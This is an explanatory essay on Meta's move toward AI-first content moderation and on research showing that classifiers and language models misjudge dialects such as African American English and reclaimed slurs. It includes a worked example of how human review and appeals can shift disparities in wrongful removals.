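Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* interprets Meta's announcement, which looked like a retreat from automation, as a shift from some kinds of automation to generative AI. By May 2025, Meta was using large language models to take posts out of moderators' queues when the models classified them as acceptable with high confidence. This leaves moderators more time for difficult cases, but a harassment report may be dismissed without any person reading it. Meta now waits for a report before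 acting on less severe violations, so software could make the entire decision in those cases.

In March 2026, Meta went further with "AI-first enforcement", which it is introducing in stages (*Transforming content enforcement with AI*, 2026). People still write the rules, train and test the models, and make the most complex decisions. They also have the final say on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta does not promise this for appeals about single posts, although in the EU qualified staff must supervise those decisions too.

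Meta has already moved much of its content review from people to AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would use fewer contractors. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, says that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review by June, and that Meta planned for AI to handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Both figures are shares of tasks, not of employees, although Hutchinson (2026) is titled *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*.

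Job losses began before this stage. In 2025, the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people who moderated content for Meta in Barcelona, because its contract had ended. A union is asking a Spanish court to cancel the layoffs, which it calls retaliation against workers who exercised their rights (The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026)). Telus did not cite AI, so the layoffs are weak evidence that models had taken over the work.

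Meta can reasonably argue that its models moderate better than the people they replace. Its system for detecting adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as many violations as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system reduced user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%. Keeping human reviewers in those areas could mean more wrongful removals and more missed violations.

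But in these tasks, context tends to point to one answer. The test in which Meta's models beat both its automation and its reviewers in 2025 involved scammers impersonating celebrities. A fake profile is recognizable from its details and posting patterns, whereas a joke about a politician can look just like an insult. Meta has not published comparable results for satire, political argument or reclaimed slurs, where wrongful removal does the most damage to expression. Meta says the new models cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. This helps users whose language had no tools, but the models may not be equally accurate in every language.

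### When a dialect looks like abuse

The best-known evidence that classifiers treat dialects unequally comes from a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues of datasets used to train hate-speech classifiers. Human annotators had labelled tweets in African American English as toxic more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on these labels learned the same bias and were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in that dialect.

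The problem persists, although the classifiers of 2019 are now obsolete. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score possible answers during the training of a language model. On average, these models matched human preferences 4% less accurately for texts in African American Language than for texts in White Mainstream English, and they often scored the latter higher. Reward models do not moderate posts, so this shows only one way a language model could acquire the bias.

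Reclaimed slurs are a more direct test, because the same word can be an attack or a sign of belonging. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four AI systems built for moderation on 300 posts, each containing the n-word, the b-word or the anti-gay f-word. Members of the communities concerned had already judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. None of the eight systems reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. The systems built for moderation had no clear advantage.

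The researchers also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions, which changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. A moderator who read these justifications might well trust the model more without having any better reason to.

Chance and Chang tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are far behind the best systems of late 2026, so newer models may do better. They also had to convert some outputs into the test's categories. For example, when a moderation model marked a post as unsafe, they counted this as labelling the slur derogatory, although something else in the post might have caused the result.

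The community members often disagreed with each other, which is a harder problem for the test. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), the study that produced the posts, measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and only 0.06 for the n-word. The systems therefore did worst on the n-word, where the correct label was least certain, and this may explain part of the gap. Only 21 people completed the task, mostly recruited through groups for AI researchers, and a broader sample might have shown higher or lower agreement.

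The annotators said whether they would report each post, first assuming that its author belonged to the community and then assuming the opposite. For the n-word and the f-word, scores from Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool that Google is retiring, were closer to the answers about outsiders. The tool thus scored community members' posts somewhat as if outsiders had written them. This result does not depend on finding a single right answer for each post.

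### Whether human review narrows the gap

Whether human review makes removals more equal depends on how well moderators correct a classifier's mistakes for each group. In an invented example, people write 100,000 acceptable posts in a standard language and 100,000 in a minority dialect, and the classifier wrongly flags twice as many of the dialect posts.

| | Standard language | Minority dialect | Ratio |
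|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags before review | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 to 1 |
| Reviewers correct 80% for both | 200 | 400 | 2 to 1 |
| Reviewers correct 90% for the standard language and 60% for the dialect | 100 | 800 | 8 to 1 |
| Reviewers correct 60% for the standard language and 90% for the dialect | 400 | 200 | 1 to 2 |

Reviewers who are equally good with both groups save 1,600 dialect posts but leave the ratio unchanged. The reviewers in the third row still save 1,200 of these posts, and the difference between the groups shrinks from 1,000 to 700, but a dialect speaker becomes eight times as likely as a standard speaker to lose an acceptable post. A platform could truthfully report that human review had reduced both wrongful removals and the difference between the groups, while an auditor looking at the ratio would conclude that review had made discrimination much worse.

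The 2019 experiment suggests that the third row is realistic when moderators don't know the dialect. If the classifier learned from people who misread it, a reviewer with the same background may confirm its mistakes. Meta's precision figures may not reveal these mistakes, because the company estimates them by having people label samples of removed posts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label a post and a third settles any disagreement. If they all misread the dialect, they count a wrongful removal as correct.

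Employing moderators who speak the dialect should help, but it cannot settle every case because agreement among community members is low. Whether a post containing the n-word is removed could depend largely on which Black moderator reviews it. The annotators saw isolated posts, though, without the conversation or the author's profile. A moderator who could see that two friends were joking would have much better evidence. Neither study tested whether this extra context would narrow the gap, and platforms do not publish reversal rates by dialect, so it is still unknown how much human review helps in practice.

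Reviewing removals only on appeal could widen the gap even if every moderator were fair. Suppose 10% of standard speakers appealed their wrongful removals but only 2% of dialect speakers did, perhaps because their earlier appeals had failed. Even if moderators decided every appeal correctly, 900 of 1,000 wrongful removals would remain in the first group and 1,960 of 2,000 in the second. The ratio between the groups would rise from 2 to almost 2.2.

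The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that poor understanding of a language also leads to missed abuse. A filter that mistakes a reclaimed slur for hatred may miss a real threat in local slang. Raising the removal threshold for everyone would keep some harmless posts up but leave more threats online. Better software or moderators who understand the language would protect its speakers' expression more than a general decision to remove less.
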